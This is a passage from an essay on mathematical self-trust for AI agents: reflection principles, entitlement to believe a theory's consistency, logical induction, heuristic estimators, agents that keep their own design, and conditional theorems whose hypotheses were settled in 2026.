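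Halbach's next example shows that reflection can cause inconsistency even when no truth predicate applies to sentences containing itself. The theory has an infinite series of truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences built from later ones. All the arithmetic it proves is correct, yet adding a single uniform reflection principle makes it inconsistent. The series of predicates never ends, like the sequences in which every theory trusts the next.

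Halbach admits that the objection needs more examples, and that one could call these theories unreasonable. Some other theories of truth, which Matteo Zicchetti has studied, remain consistent when one adds the principle that everything they prove is true. And the objection can't arise for an arithmetical theory that is sound, because every theory in its progression is sound too. This is some comfort to people who use PA, but the safety of reflection then depends on PA being sound, which is what they wanted to find out.

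Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". On his account, people who accept PA quickly come to accept a theory of truth for it too, or a structure that its axioms describe. They use this to prove soundness informally, forget where it came from, and conclude that the reflection principle was implicit in PA all along. This fits the arguments above rather well, since Brauer's line 1 and the application of axiomatic reflection to U each bring in something that T lacks. Most people who accept PA probably do accept some such extra principle, but it should then count as one of their assumptions, and a designer who wants a machine to have it must add it.

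### Trust without evidence

Philosophers disagree about what gives a person the right to believe Con(T). The most influential proposal is Crispin Wright's notion of *entitlement*, which he developed in 2004 as an answer to scepticism about the external world.

Wright considers this argument: I seem to see my hands; therefore I have hands; therefore there is an external world. Wright thinks nobody can gain a reason to believe the conclusion this way. What I seem to see supports the claim that I have hands only if there is an external world, so the argument takes its conclusion for granted. Wright responds that people may rely on the conclusion without evidence, because any inquiry into what the world is like presupposes it.

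More generally, Wright describes a *cognitive project* as a question together with a procedure for answering it, such as "what time is it?" and looking at one's watch. A presupposition of the project is a claim that one couldn't doubt without doubting the point of the project or one's competence to carry it out. People are entitled to rely on a presupposition, without evidence, under two conditions:

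- They have no sufficient reason to believe it false.
- Any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure.

Horsten treats PA as a project in this sense. Its questions are those of arithmetic, and its procedure is to look for proofs and refutations in PA. The project presupposes that PA is consistent, and this presupposition seems to meet both conditions. Nobody has found a contradiction in PA, and the known proofs of Con(PA) rely on set theory or on the absence of infinite descents below ε0. The first condition also excludes some bad cases. For example, someone who adds the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA can prove that the resulting theory is inconsistent, which is surely a reason to doubt its consistency.

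Horsten then describes how a mathematician might go from relying on consistency to believing in it. At the start, the mathematician justifiably believes the axioms of PA, believes any theorem they prove from those axioms, and has never thought about consistency.

1. The mathematician notices that they accept each basic axiom, and that they would accept induction for any arithmetical property at all. By induction on the length of proofs, they conclude that they are disposed to believe everything PA proves.
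2. They realise that if they ever derived a contradiction, their commitment to PA would collapse. They can now either weaken that commitment or keep it. If they keep it in full, reason requires them to believe that PA is consistent.
3. They work out, as Gödel did, how to express provability in arithmetic, and so arrive at a belief in the arithmetical sentence Con(PA).

The inductions at stages 1 and 3 use new vocabulary, such as "I am disposed to believe x", but they prove nothing new in the language of PA. The consistency of PA therefore enters at stage 2, where the mathematician starts to believe something for which they have given no argument. Horsten maintains that they are entitled to this belief, which is warranted but not justified, and that they can even *know* Con(PA) in this way if they already knew the axioms.

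Horsten defends only the weaker reading of the thesis, on which a mathematician may stop at any stage, or give up some confidence in PA, without being irrational. The account also covers only consistency, because stronger reflection principles may need the concept of truth. Horsten leaves open how a person would acquire that concept.

The conditional rule appeals to designers because an agent that acts under it has proved "if T is consistent, this works", so a designer with a warranted belief in Con(T) could conclude that the action will work. But this reasoning covers only one action at a time. To trust the rule itself, the designer also has to believe that T + Con(T) is consistent, and for that they would have to repeat the process with T + Con(T) as the new project.

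### Objections to entitlement

One worry is that entitlement is too easy to get. Cezary Cieśliński suggested the example of someone who believes whatever a guru teaches because they assume the guru is holy. The follower notices that they rely on the guru, continues to do so, and comes to believe the guru is reliable. Horsten answers that the follower's belief isn't warranted, because they had no justification for believing the teachings in the first place, whereas the mathematician was justified in believing the axioms. This answer works, but it limits entitlement. Reflection can extend a warrant the axioms already have, but it can't help someone who is asking whether to accept the axioms at all.

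Wright and Horsten also disagree about what entitlement permits. Wright thinks people may trust or rely on a presupposition but have no right to *believe* it, for the same reason that the argument about hands fails. Horsten thinks the mathematician has earned the right to believe through the work of reflection, which could have gone wrong. This reply isn't entirely convincing, because the work shows only that the mathematician has been relying on consistency and doesn't make a contradiction in PA any less likely.

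Brauer also argues that an inquiry that presupposes consistency gives a person a practical reason to proceed as if their axioms were consistent, but that a practical reason isn't evidence. Even the practical reason doesn't quite support assuming full consistency. Brauer mentions "almost consistent" theories, whose contradictions appear only at the end of proofs too long for anyone to carry out. Such a theory might be perfectly reliable in practice. If it gave a short proof that a program never does harm, and a calculation then exposed an early harm, the two together would give a fairly short proof of a contradiction. So if every proof of a contradiction in the theory is astronomically long, any harm that the short proof failed to exclude must lie astronomically far in the future. People who use T for finite purposes therefore presuppose only that it has no contradiction that anyone could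 actually derive.

Łełyk and Nicolai make the opposite objection. They argue that their derivation justifies reflection principles from more basic ones, so these principles fail Wright's second condition. If they are right, nobody needs entitlement here. But their derivation depends on the step the doubter refused, from the separate sentences C(n) to the single claim that C(n) holds for every n. Halbach is more critical of the whole approach, because logicians have made bad mistakes in formulating systems of rules. He wouldn't accept Horsten's reasoning in a logic exam in place of a proper proof of soundness.

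These objections mostly don't challenge the right to *act*. Wright grants it, and Brauer allows that the practical argument is fine as far as it goes. According to Horsten, a mathematician who reaches stage 2 and can't bring themselves to believe that PA is consistent may continue "as if PA holds" and resolve to stop if a contradiction turns up. Horsten knows mathematicians who treat ZFC this way. Their published work looks no different from anyone else's, but they no longer believe the axioms without reservation. Horsten adds that they couldn't rationally do so. It is incoherent to be fully certain of each axiom while regarding a contradiction as a real possibility.

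### Accepting axioms only as an instrument

An agent that merely uses its axioms is more like this cautious mathematician than like a believer. In *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, Castaldo and Głowacki (2024) ask what such use commits a person to. They contrast instrumental acceptance with *foundational* acceptance, which most of the literature on implicit commitment discusses.

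Their case study is KF, a theory of truth that Feferman based on the work of Saul Kripke. KF reasons with classical logic, but the notion of truth it describes leaves some sentences neither true nor false. As a result, KF proves some sentences without proving that they are true. For instance, it proves "the liar sentence holds or it doesn't" by classical logic, but it doesn't prove that this disjunction is true. *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program* (2020) explains that William Reinhardt responded in the 1980s with a proposal modelled on Hilbert's programme. Reinhardt would use KF as an instrument and take seriously only those sentences A for which KF proves "A is true", which Kripke's theory guarantees are acceptable. The rest of KF would serve only to derive these sentences, much as Hilbert's ideal statements served to derive real ones.

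Castaldo and Głowacki set out several formal theories of accepting KF in Reinhardt's way. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, even this kind of acceptance brings nontrivial commitments, though weaker ones than foundational acceptance does. So a person can't avoid every commitment by saying the axioms are only a tool.

In arithmetic, what an instrumental user must assume depends on which theorems they act on. Consistency is enough for acting on proofs that a program never does harm, and Σ1-soundness is enough for proofs that it eventually succeeds. Neither use requires the uniform reflection principle, which covers every arithmetical property and which Łełyk and Nicolai derive for people who believe the axioms.

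The designer who deploys the agent makes the assumption, since nothing in the agent's program corresponds to it. A cautious mathematician would stop on finding a proof of 0 = 1, but an agent following the plain rule would keep searching and take the first action for which it found a proof, unless someone had written an instruction to halt.

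## Degrees of confidence in one's axioms

Mathematicians who use ZFC without quite believing it presumably still have a good deal of confidence in its axioms. An agent could treat its own axioms the same way, assigning a probability to T being sound and weighing that probability against what it stands to gain or lose.

### Weighing the stakes

Suppose an agent has a proof in T that an action works. The agent is 99.9% confident that T is sound, in which case the action does work. If T isn't sound, the conclusion may still happen to be true, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it is false. The risk of failure is then

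(1 − 0.999) × 0.1 = 0.0001.

Let success be worth 1 and doing nothing be worth 0. If failure is worth −1,000, the expected value of acting is 0.9999 − 0.1, or about 0.9, so the agent should act. If failure is worth −100,000, the expected value is 0.9999 − 10, or about −9, so the agent should do nothing. The plain rule and the conditional rule give the same answer in both cases, because they depend only on whether a proof exists.

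If an agent takes a thousand such actions, the chance of at least one failure is no more than 0.1%, because all the proofs rely on the same axioms and there is only a 0.1% chance that T is unsound. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be almost 10%. The same bound holds for a chain of successors that all follow the plain rule in T. A parent that is 99.9% confident that T is sound can be at least 99.9% confident that the whole chain is safe, however long it is, without having to prove T's soundness.

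This seems to remove the Löbian obstacle, but only for successors simpler than the parent. The parent now acts on probabilities, so to approve a copy of itself, it also needs some confidence in the probabilities the copy will assign.

### Where the numbers come from

The 0.999 can't come from a proof in T. Decades of use without a contradiction are some evidence that T is consistent, though a consistent but unsound theory would also have produced no contradictions. For a goal such as "never do harm", the agent needs only a probability that T is consistent, which can't be lower than its probability that T is sound.

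If an agent uses a larger mathematical theory to calculate the probability that its axioms are consistent, the same question arises about the larger theory. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) develops a theory of inductive reasoning that can take set theory as a starting point, and notes that anyone who includes ZFC has to assume something that ensures its consistency. One such assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which ZFC can't prove if ZFC is consistent.

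The 0.1 is at least as hard to justify. It depends partly on how the agent got its proof. Professor Quirrell would look for a program that T wrongly proves safe. If he can always find one when T is unsound, the 0.1 becomes 1 and the risk of failure rises to 0.001. If a failure loses 1,000, the expected value of acting is then 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, so the agent should no longer act.

To estimate the 0.1, the agent has to reason about cases in which its own axioms are wrong. If T is inconsistent, it proves both that the action works and that it doesn't, so T is no help. Standard probability theory isn't much better, because it requires certainty about every logical consequence of what one is certain of. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect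 Bayesian reasoner has to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner would also have noticed any contradiction in T already, so it is a poor model for an agent that worries about contradictions it hasn't found.

### Knowing one's own probabilities approximately

In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász made an early attempt to combine probability with self-reference. A language like that of arithmetic can't define truth for all its own sentences, but according to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they showed that such a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function, P.

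P has to be coherent, which means that the possible worlds in which T's axioms hold can be weighted so that P(A) is the total weight of the worlds where A is true. The system's beliefs about P should also be accurate. Ideally, P(A) would lie between a and b exactly when the system is certain that it does. But no P can meet this requirement for a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) is below 1". If P(G) were below 1, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. If P(G) were 1, the system would be certain that P(G) was below 1, and by the same requirement P(G) would have to be below 1.

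The 2013 principle keeps only one direction. For every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

*if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.*

Since a and b can be arbitrarily close, the system's information about its own probabilities is accurate to within any positive margin of error, but not always exact. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the system assigns G a probability below 30%".

1. If P(G) were above 0.3, the system would be certain of that. It would then be certain that G is false, and P(G) would be 0.
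2. If P(G) were below 0.3, the system would be certain of that too. It would then be certain of G, and P(G) would be 1.
3. So P(G) is exactly 0.3. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.299 and 0.301, but not whether it is below 0.3.

If the system could determine P(G) exactly, the contradiction would return, because it would find that P(G) isn't below 0.3 and set P(G) to 0.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sketches why a suitable P exists. The proof pairs each candidate for P with the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P(A) < b" about that candidate. A fixed-point theorem from topology shows that some candidate belongs to its own set. The proof gives no practical way to compute such a P.

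The system also can't be certain that it obeys the principle. Suppose it were certain of this and also that P is coherent. Let G now be equivalent to "G has a probability below 1".

1. The system can reason that if P(G) were below 1, the principle would make it certain of this, and hence of G, so P(G) would be 1. It concludes with certainty that P(G) is 1.
2. It is therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) is in fact 0.
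3. By the principle, it is certain that P(G) is below 1, which contradicts line 1.

The position is much like Gödel's. A system can have the property but can't be sure that it has it.

The construction also does not resolve the original doubt, because P assigns probability 1 to every axiom of T. If T is inconsistent, its axioms hold in no world, so no coherent P exists.

### Betting on consistency

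Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a market. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day n is the probability the system gives the sentence that day. A separate process gradually lists the theorems of T. Traders are efficient programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. If A and not-A together cost only 80 cents, for example, a trader can profit by buying both, whatever A means. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices against which no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

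Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such prices. If T is consistent, they prove the following about any logical inductor over T:

- Take any computable function f, however fast it grows. The probability on day n that T has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols tends to 1.
- This also holds for every other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including stronger ones. An inductor over PA learns to trust ZFC in this sense, if ZFC is consistent.
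- Given an efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, the probability on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.
- The probability of Con(T) itself tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

Anyone who assumes theories are consistent until a contradiction turns up would satisfy the first two statements. The third is more impressive, because the inductor has to identify inconsistent theories from a pattern, before their contradictions are found.

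The fourth holds because T proves neither Con(T) nor its negation. Suppose the price of Con(T) fell towards 0. A trader with one dollar could spend 50 cents on a share when the price dropped below ½, 25 cents on another when it dropped below ¼, and so on. T never disproves Con(T), so these shares could still pay, and the trader's possible profit would be unlimited. The price therefore can't fall to 0, and the same strategy with not-Con(T) keeps it from rising to 1. For a theory that proves its own inconsistency, such as PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent", the price does fall to 0.

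The first statement gives useful assurance to an agent that cares about harm only up to some distant but computable date. If a program with a short proof of safety did harm by that date, T would have a contradiction of bounded length, and the inductor learns to assign a low probability to such contradictions.

But logical induction doesn't supply the 0.999. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the limit for Con(T) need not be particularly high. They prove only that it stays some distance from 0 and 1, and that distance may be very small if the sentence is complicated. Different inductors may settle on different limits, and none of their theorems determines which limit is right.

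The inductor's estimate of how likely the action is to fail if T is inconsistent is no better. Conditioning an inductor over T on a sentence B gives an inductor over T + B, so conditioning on not-Con(T) gives an inductor over T with the added axiom "T is inconsistent". That theory is consistent if T is, and it still proves everything T proves. So if T proves that the action works, the inductor's probability that it works, given that T is inconsistent, tends to 1. The 0.1 in the example is then replaced by something close to 0, and the agent again acts on whatever T proves, whatever the stakes. This happens because the inductor's "inconsistent" worlds are ones in which T's axioms all hold and a contradiction lies beyond every computable bound, whereas a designer worries about a contradiction that somebody might find.

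Garrabrant and colleagues list as open the related problem of how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. Once the theorem was proved, anything could be derived from its negation, including 1 = 2. An inductor may well give reasonable answers to such questions before a proof is found, but this is not guaranteed.

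If T is inconsistent, the guarantees no longer hold, because once the process that lists theorems produces a contradiction, no possible outcome remains in which to settle the bets. A sensible precaution is to run the inductor on a weaker theory, such as PA, and let it bet on the stronger one. An inductor can even start from pure logic, with no mathematical axioms. If ZFC is consistent, the inductor then gives a positive limiting probability to all the axioms of ZFC holding together. This is probably as close as logical induction comes to a degree of confidence in the axioms themselves, but the theorem guarantees only that this probability is above 0.

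### Trusting one's later beliefs

Inductors are better at trusting their own later beliefs, and a parent needs this kind of trust to approve a copy. Garrabrant and colleagues consider an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, one for each day n, and pair each sentence with a later day f(n). They prove that as n grows, the inductor's probability for the nth sentence on day n gets arbitrarily close to the probability it expects to assign on day f(n). So it doesn't keep thinking a claim is unlikely while expecting to find it likely later.

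They also prove a stronger result that is roughly a reflection principle for probabilities:

*given that I will later assign A a probability above p, A has a probability of at least about p now.*

The theorem's condition has to take effect gradually as the inductor's later probability passes p. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that with precise access to its later probabilities, the inductor could outperform its later self on some sentences. For example, let A be equivalent to "on day f(n), I will assign A less than 50%". If the inductor learned that its later probability would be exactly 50%, it would know that A was false and would disagree with its later self. If it learned only that the later probability would be extremely close to 50%, it would answer roughly 50%.

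Garrabrant and colleagues say the inductor resists paradox because traders must change their orders continuously as prices change. If traders could buy A at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price of 50 cents or more, no price would balance the market. With continuous orders, some price always balances it.

These results hold only in the limit, so they guarantee nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. They also concern only beliefs. A parent that trusts its successor's probabilities still has to work out what the successor will do with them, which is the problem in the procrastination paradox.

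### Arguments that can be overturned

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe statements they can't prove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use the example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If the primality of x and that of x + 2 are independent, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², which suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs. The assumption of independence is open to revision. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until one notices that one of x and x + 1 is always even.

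A *heuristic estimator* would turn such reasoning into a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess about the statement's probability. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and treating quantities as independent if no argument connects them. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. Logical inductors come to have a similar property, in that they can't predict which way their later beliefs will move.

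Christiano and colleagues ask, in an appendix they call speculative, what a good estimator would conclude about the consistency of ZFC. Its default answer would probably be that ZFC is inconsistent, because there are infinitely many proofs, and if each has some independent chance of ending in a contradiction, one of them almost surely will. Changing this answer would require an argument based on the structure of the axioms.

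One candidate is the standard picture of sets being built in stages from simpler ones. If the stages go on long enough to reach an inaccessible cardinal, all the axioms of ZFC are true of the sets built by then, so ZFC is consistent. But Christiano and colleagues have no idea whether an estimator would find such a cardinal plausible.

The other candidate relies on self-trust. Suppose the estimator accepts the axioms of ZFC and also treats the existence of a good argument for a claim as a reason to believe the claim, even if it hasn't seen the argument.

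1. For every finite set of ZFC's axioms, ZFC proves that the set is consistent. ZFC can also prove that all these proofs exist.
2. The estimator counts the existence of each proof as an argument, so it considers each finite set almost surely consistent, meaning consistent with probability 1.
3. There are only countably many finite sets of axioms, so almost surely all of them are consistent.
4. A proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many axioms, so ZFC is almost surely consistent.

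Löb's theorem doesn't seem to block this. The estimator treats the existence of an argument for A as a reason to believe A that it can later set aside, and it doesn't assign a high probability to the sentence "if there is an argument for A, then A".

The argument goes from a claim about each finite set to a claim about all of them, as Weaver's third axiom for "assertible" does. Logical inductors don't make that inference. PA also proves that each finite set of its own axioms is consistent, so in the limit an inductor over PA becomes certain of each of these claims, but it still assigns Con(PA) a probability below 1.

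A proof of a contradiction in ZFC would overturn the conclusion, though Christiano and colleagues remark that the estimator would then have bigger problems, since there would be convincing arguments for anything. Until someone finds a contradiction, the argument gives little protection against trusting an inconsistent theory. Such a theory would also prove that each finite set of its axioms is consistent, so an estimator that accepted it could use the same four steps to conclude that the theory is almost surely consistent.

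An agent also can't put this probability of 1 directly into its expected-value calculation. Christiano and colleagues stress that an estimator's probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that a new argument will change the estimate. The claim about primes that differ by 1 also had a probability of 1 until someone noticed that one number in each pair must be even. An agent that used such a probability would act no matter how bad the consequences of being wrong were.

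The mathematician Timothy Gowers's "no-coincidence principle", discussed in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives another reason to hope for an argument of this kind. It holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always happens for a reason. If ZFC is consistent, infinitely many proofs all avoid a contradiction, which looks like an outrageous coincidence by the default estimate. Christiano and colleagues think most well-studied regularities in mathematics have at least an informal explanation, but they name the consistency of strong axiom systems as the best candidate for an exception.

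### Agents that keep their own design

Probabilities affect an agent's behaviour only through a rule for choosing actions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would leave its own design alone. They say that one decision-maker trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it doesn't prefer to. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They call their results mathematical sketches.

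Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a complete policy at once, with an action for every possible situation. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Every policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this involves hardly any trust, because a single calculation has already settled every later decision.

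UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent has to choose between a green and a red button twice, and doesn't remember the first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red now. Such an agent might have a reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues first rule this out by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good. They find the resulting theorem unsatisfying because this assumption amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

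Their main theorem replaces that assumption. It allows only modifications that force one particular action, x, in one other situation, and x can't itself be a self-modification. The proof then compares forcing x with leaving the choice open:

1. By a fairness assumption, forcing x is worth as much as behaving the same way now and choosing x freely in the other situation.
2. This is worth no more than the best available pair of actions for the two situations, where the present one is not a self-modification.
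3. By an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well as that pair if, in the other situation, it takes whichever action belongs to the best pair, without knowing now which action that is.
4. By two further assumptions, the agent is certain that its usual rule for the other situation will select that action, and that it will follow the rule. Forcing x therefore can't be better than leaving its design alone.

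The agent doesn't have to predict its other choice, so it can approve a decision-maker whose actions it can't work out in advance. But most of the trust comes from the assumption in step 3, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that this assumption nearly violates the principle that a parent shouldn't need to foresee its successor's choices. Their agent has faith in its later maximising, much as an agent with a reflection principle has faith in its later proofs, but no known theorem shows that faith in later maximising leads to a contradiction.

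The result also does not rule out self-modification, since an agent with no strict preference for changing itself may be indifferent and change anyway. The theorem takes the agent's probabilities as given, so an agent with badly mistaken probabilities would also keep its design if it met the assumptions. Its satisfaction with itself is therefore no evidence that it is right. The proof also requires probabilities for statements about the agent's own expectations, which the 2013 system could supply in principle but not in practice. Logical induction is computable, but an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a serious problem for a decision theory that relies on what the agent would have wanted at the start.

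*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace the faith with learning. It first lets the agent overestimate the best pair's value by some amount ε, relative to what the agent expects from its later choice. Self-modification can then look at most ε better than leaving the design alone, because the other steps of the proof don't magnify the error. The paper then considers an agent that repeatedly tests which actions deliver the rewards it expects, and shows that under certain conditions the agent's error averages out to 0 over time.

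One of these conditions is that the agent's action in one situation is independent of its action in the other. According to the paper, this condition can be dropped if the agent either settles for a more limited kind of optimality or takes on an obligation to explore its environment.

An average that tends to 0 still allows large errors, even infinitely many if they become rare enough. That may be acceptable for an agent that can recover from mistakes. But in the doubling game a single bad program ends everything, so an agent can't learn by exploration which programs self-destruct. Demski and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for self-modifications that change an agent permanently, since the agent never observes all their consequences in finite time.

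## Relying on unproved hypotheses, and recovering from false axioms

Mathematicians who build on an unproved hypothesis sometimes find out whether it is true, while an agent that puts a probability on its axioms may never find out how good its estimate was. In the autumn of 2026, proofs settled the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions and the Unique Games Conjecture, and an algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Researchers had used each hypothesis to prove *conditional* theorems, of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then A". Such a theorem is correct whether or not the hypothesis is true, but anyone who acts on A relies on the hypothesis, just as an agent under the conditional rule relies on Con(T).

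### A test for prime numbers

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregularly the primes are distributed. The generalized version does the same for primes of a particular kind, such as those that end in 7, which number theorists count with Dirichlet L-functions. In 1976 Gary Miller used it to design a fast test of whether a large odd number n is prime:

1. Write n − 1 as a power of 2 times an odd number d.
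2. Choose a base a, and calculate the remainders of a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d) and so on, up to a^((n−1)/2), on division by n.
3. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither is the case, n is composite.
4. Repeat this for every a from 2 to 2(ln n)².

The number 2,047, which is 23 × 89, passes for a = 2 but fails for a = 3. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every composite n fails for at least one base in the range, so a number that passes for all of them is prime. A 100-digit number needs at most about 106,000 bases, which a computer can easily test.

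The answer "composite" was always reliable, because a failing base proves it. The answer "prime" depended on the hypothesis until November 2026. People mostly avoided relying on the hypothesis. Michael Rabin showed that at least three quarters of all bases expose a composite number, so 40 random bases will miss one with a probability of at most 1 in 4^40. This let people accept a known, very small error rate instead of an unproved hypothesis. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a test that is efficient in theory and needs neither randomness nor a hypothesis, though it is slower than Miller's. The new proof therefore made Miller's "prime" answers unconditional without much changing how people use the test.

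Number theorists sometimes removed the condition without settling whether it was true. Carl Friedrich Gauss had conjectured that the class numbers of imaginary quadratic fields, which measure how badly unique factorisation fails in certain number systems, grow without limit. Erich Hecke proved this assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, and in 1934 Hans Heilbronn, building on work by Max Deuring, proved it assuming the hypothesis is false. Together, the two proofs establish the conjecture unconditionally. Weaver's agent was in a similar position when it knew that its spaceship was either safe or provably safe.

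Other results are still conditional because, as Sutherland points out, the new theorem covers only Dirichlet L-functions. Christopher Hooley's 1967 proof of Artin's conjecture, which implies that 1/p has the longest possible repeating decimal for infinitely many primes p, assumes the hypothesis for a larger family of functions.

### A limit on approximation

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns systems of equations of the form x − y = b, where only the remainders on division by some large prime p matter. He conjectured that even when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies at least 1%. This means that an efficient method for finding one could also be used to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

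Its best-known consequence is about dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s by Michel Goemans and David Williamson always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. Khot and three colleagues showed that if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. Prasad Raghavendra later proved a similar result for a whole class of problems. These theorems gave researchers a reason to stop looking for better algorithms, although many of them doubted the conjecture, according to the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*.

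OpenAI released its proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. The limits on how well efficient algorithms can approximate now depend on one unproved hypothesis, P ≠ NP, instead of two. If P = NP, even the NP-hard problems would be easy. Aaronson reports that the release also contained direct proofs of the conjecture's main applications. These don't use the conjecture, so the applications would still hold if its proof contained a mistake.

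### Lower bounds that lost their support

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Given n switches and a list of rules, the task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. Trying all the settings takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the number of steps must grow exponentially with n for any algorithm. Under the strong version, SETH, no algorithm does much better than trying every setting as rules are allowed to name more and more switches.

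*Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses* (2022) reports that researchers had derived "an enormous number of lower bounds" from SETH. For example, if SETH is true, no algorithm for comparing two long texts letter by letter can be much faster than the standard one, whose running time grows with the square of their length. Such theorems can be useful even to people who don't believe SETH. In his slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Ryan Williams presents several of its consequences, then says he believes it is false, which he calls the minority opinion. For someone with that view, a proof that a problem is hard if SETH is true also suggests a way to refute SETH, by finding a fast algorithm for the problem.

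On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is slower than any exponential in n. This refutes ETH, and also SETH, because SETH implies ETH. Williams led the checking and explanation of the result, and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose own hypothesis it refuted, to help, as Xu (2026) reported in *China Science Daily*.

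The conditional theorems are still true, but only because a conditional is always true when its "if" part is false. They no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard. The refutation doesn't show that the problems are easy, though, since comparing texts may need quadratic time for some other reason. The refutation also yields new lower bounds, because Carmosino, Gao and colleagues (2015) had shown that certain circuits can't compute certain functions if a variant of SETH is false. The variant concerns proofs that a puzzle has no solution, and OpenAI's algorithm provides such proofs quickly, so it refutes the variant too.

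In practice, almost nothing changed. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the released algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one. Anyone who had used the lower bounds to predict how long real computations would take could therefore keep doing so. The case resembles the "almost consistent" theories that Brauer describes, whose contradictions are too far away to matter.

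Besides SETH, researchers often relied on two other hypotheses about running times. One was that finding three numbers that add up to 0 in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, and the other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³. Nobody knew of a formal connection between the three hypotheses, so some researchers derived lower bounds from the weaker assumption that at least one of them is true, and regarded these bounds as safer. But on 5 October Virginia Williams and Josh Alman posted algorithms, based on an idea from an Anthropic model, that solve the two problems in about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. The refutation of SETH then meant that all three hypotheses had failed within three weeks, which left even these lower bounds without support.

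The hypotheses had no known logical connection, but the evidence for them was much the same. Many capable people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, and all this evidence lost its force once AI models could search better. Some of the evidence that PA is consistent is similarly that nobody has found a contradiction. PA's consistency has other support, including Gentzen's proof, but an agent estimating the probability that its axioms are consistent shouldn't count a long, fruitless search as many independent tests.

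### Questions the usual axioms can't settle

Mathematicians settled all of these hypotheses with the axioms they already had, but this isn't always possible. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, which is about the number of points on a line. Nobody can be sure in advance that a hypothesis isn't of this kind. We do know in advance, however, that ZFC can't prove Con(ZFC) if ZFC is consistent.

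Consistency proofs exist, but each relies on a theory that is stronger in some respect. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, proves ZF consistent in a part of Lean's type theory, assuming only the law of excluded middle in addition. Anyone who doubts ZF has at least as much reason to doubt that part of Lean. Such proofs are more useful when the theory being proved consistent is less familiar than the one used to prove it. W. V. Quine proposed the set theory New Foundations in 1937, and for decades nobody knew whether it was consistent. Randall Holmes had claimed a proof since 2010, and *New Foundations is consistent* describes how Lean verified the difficult part of it.

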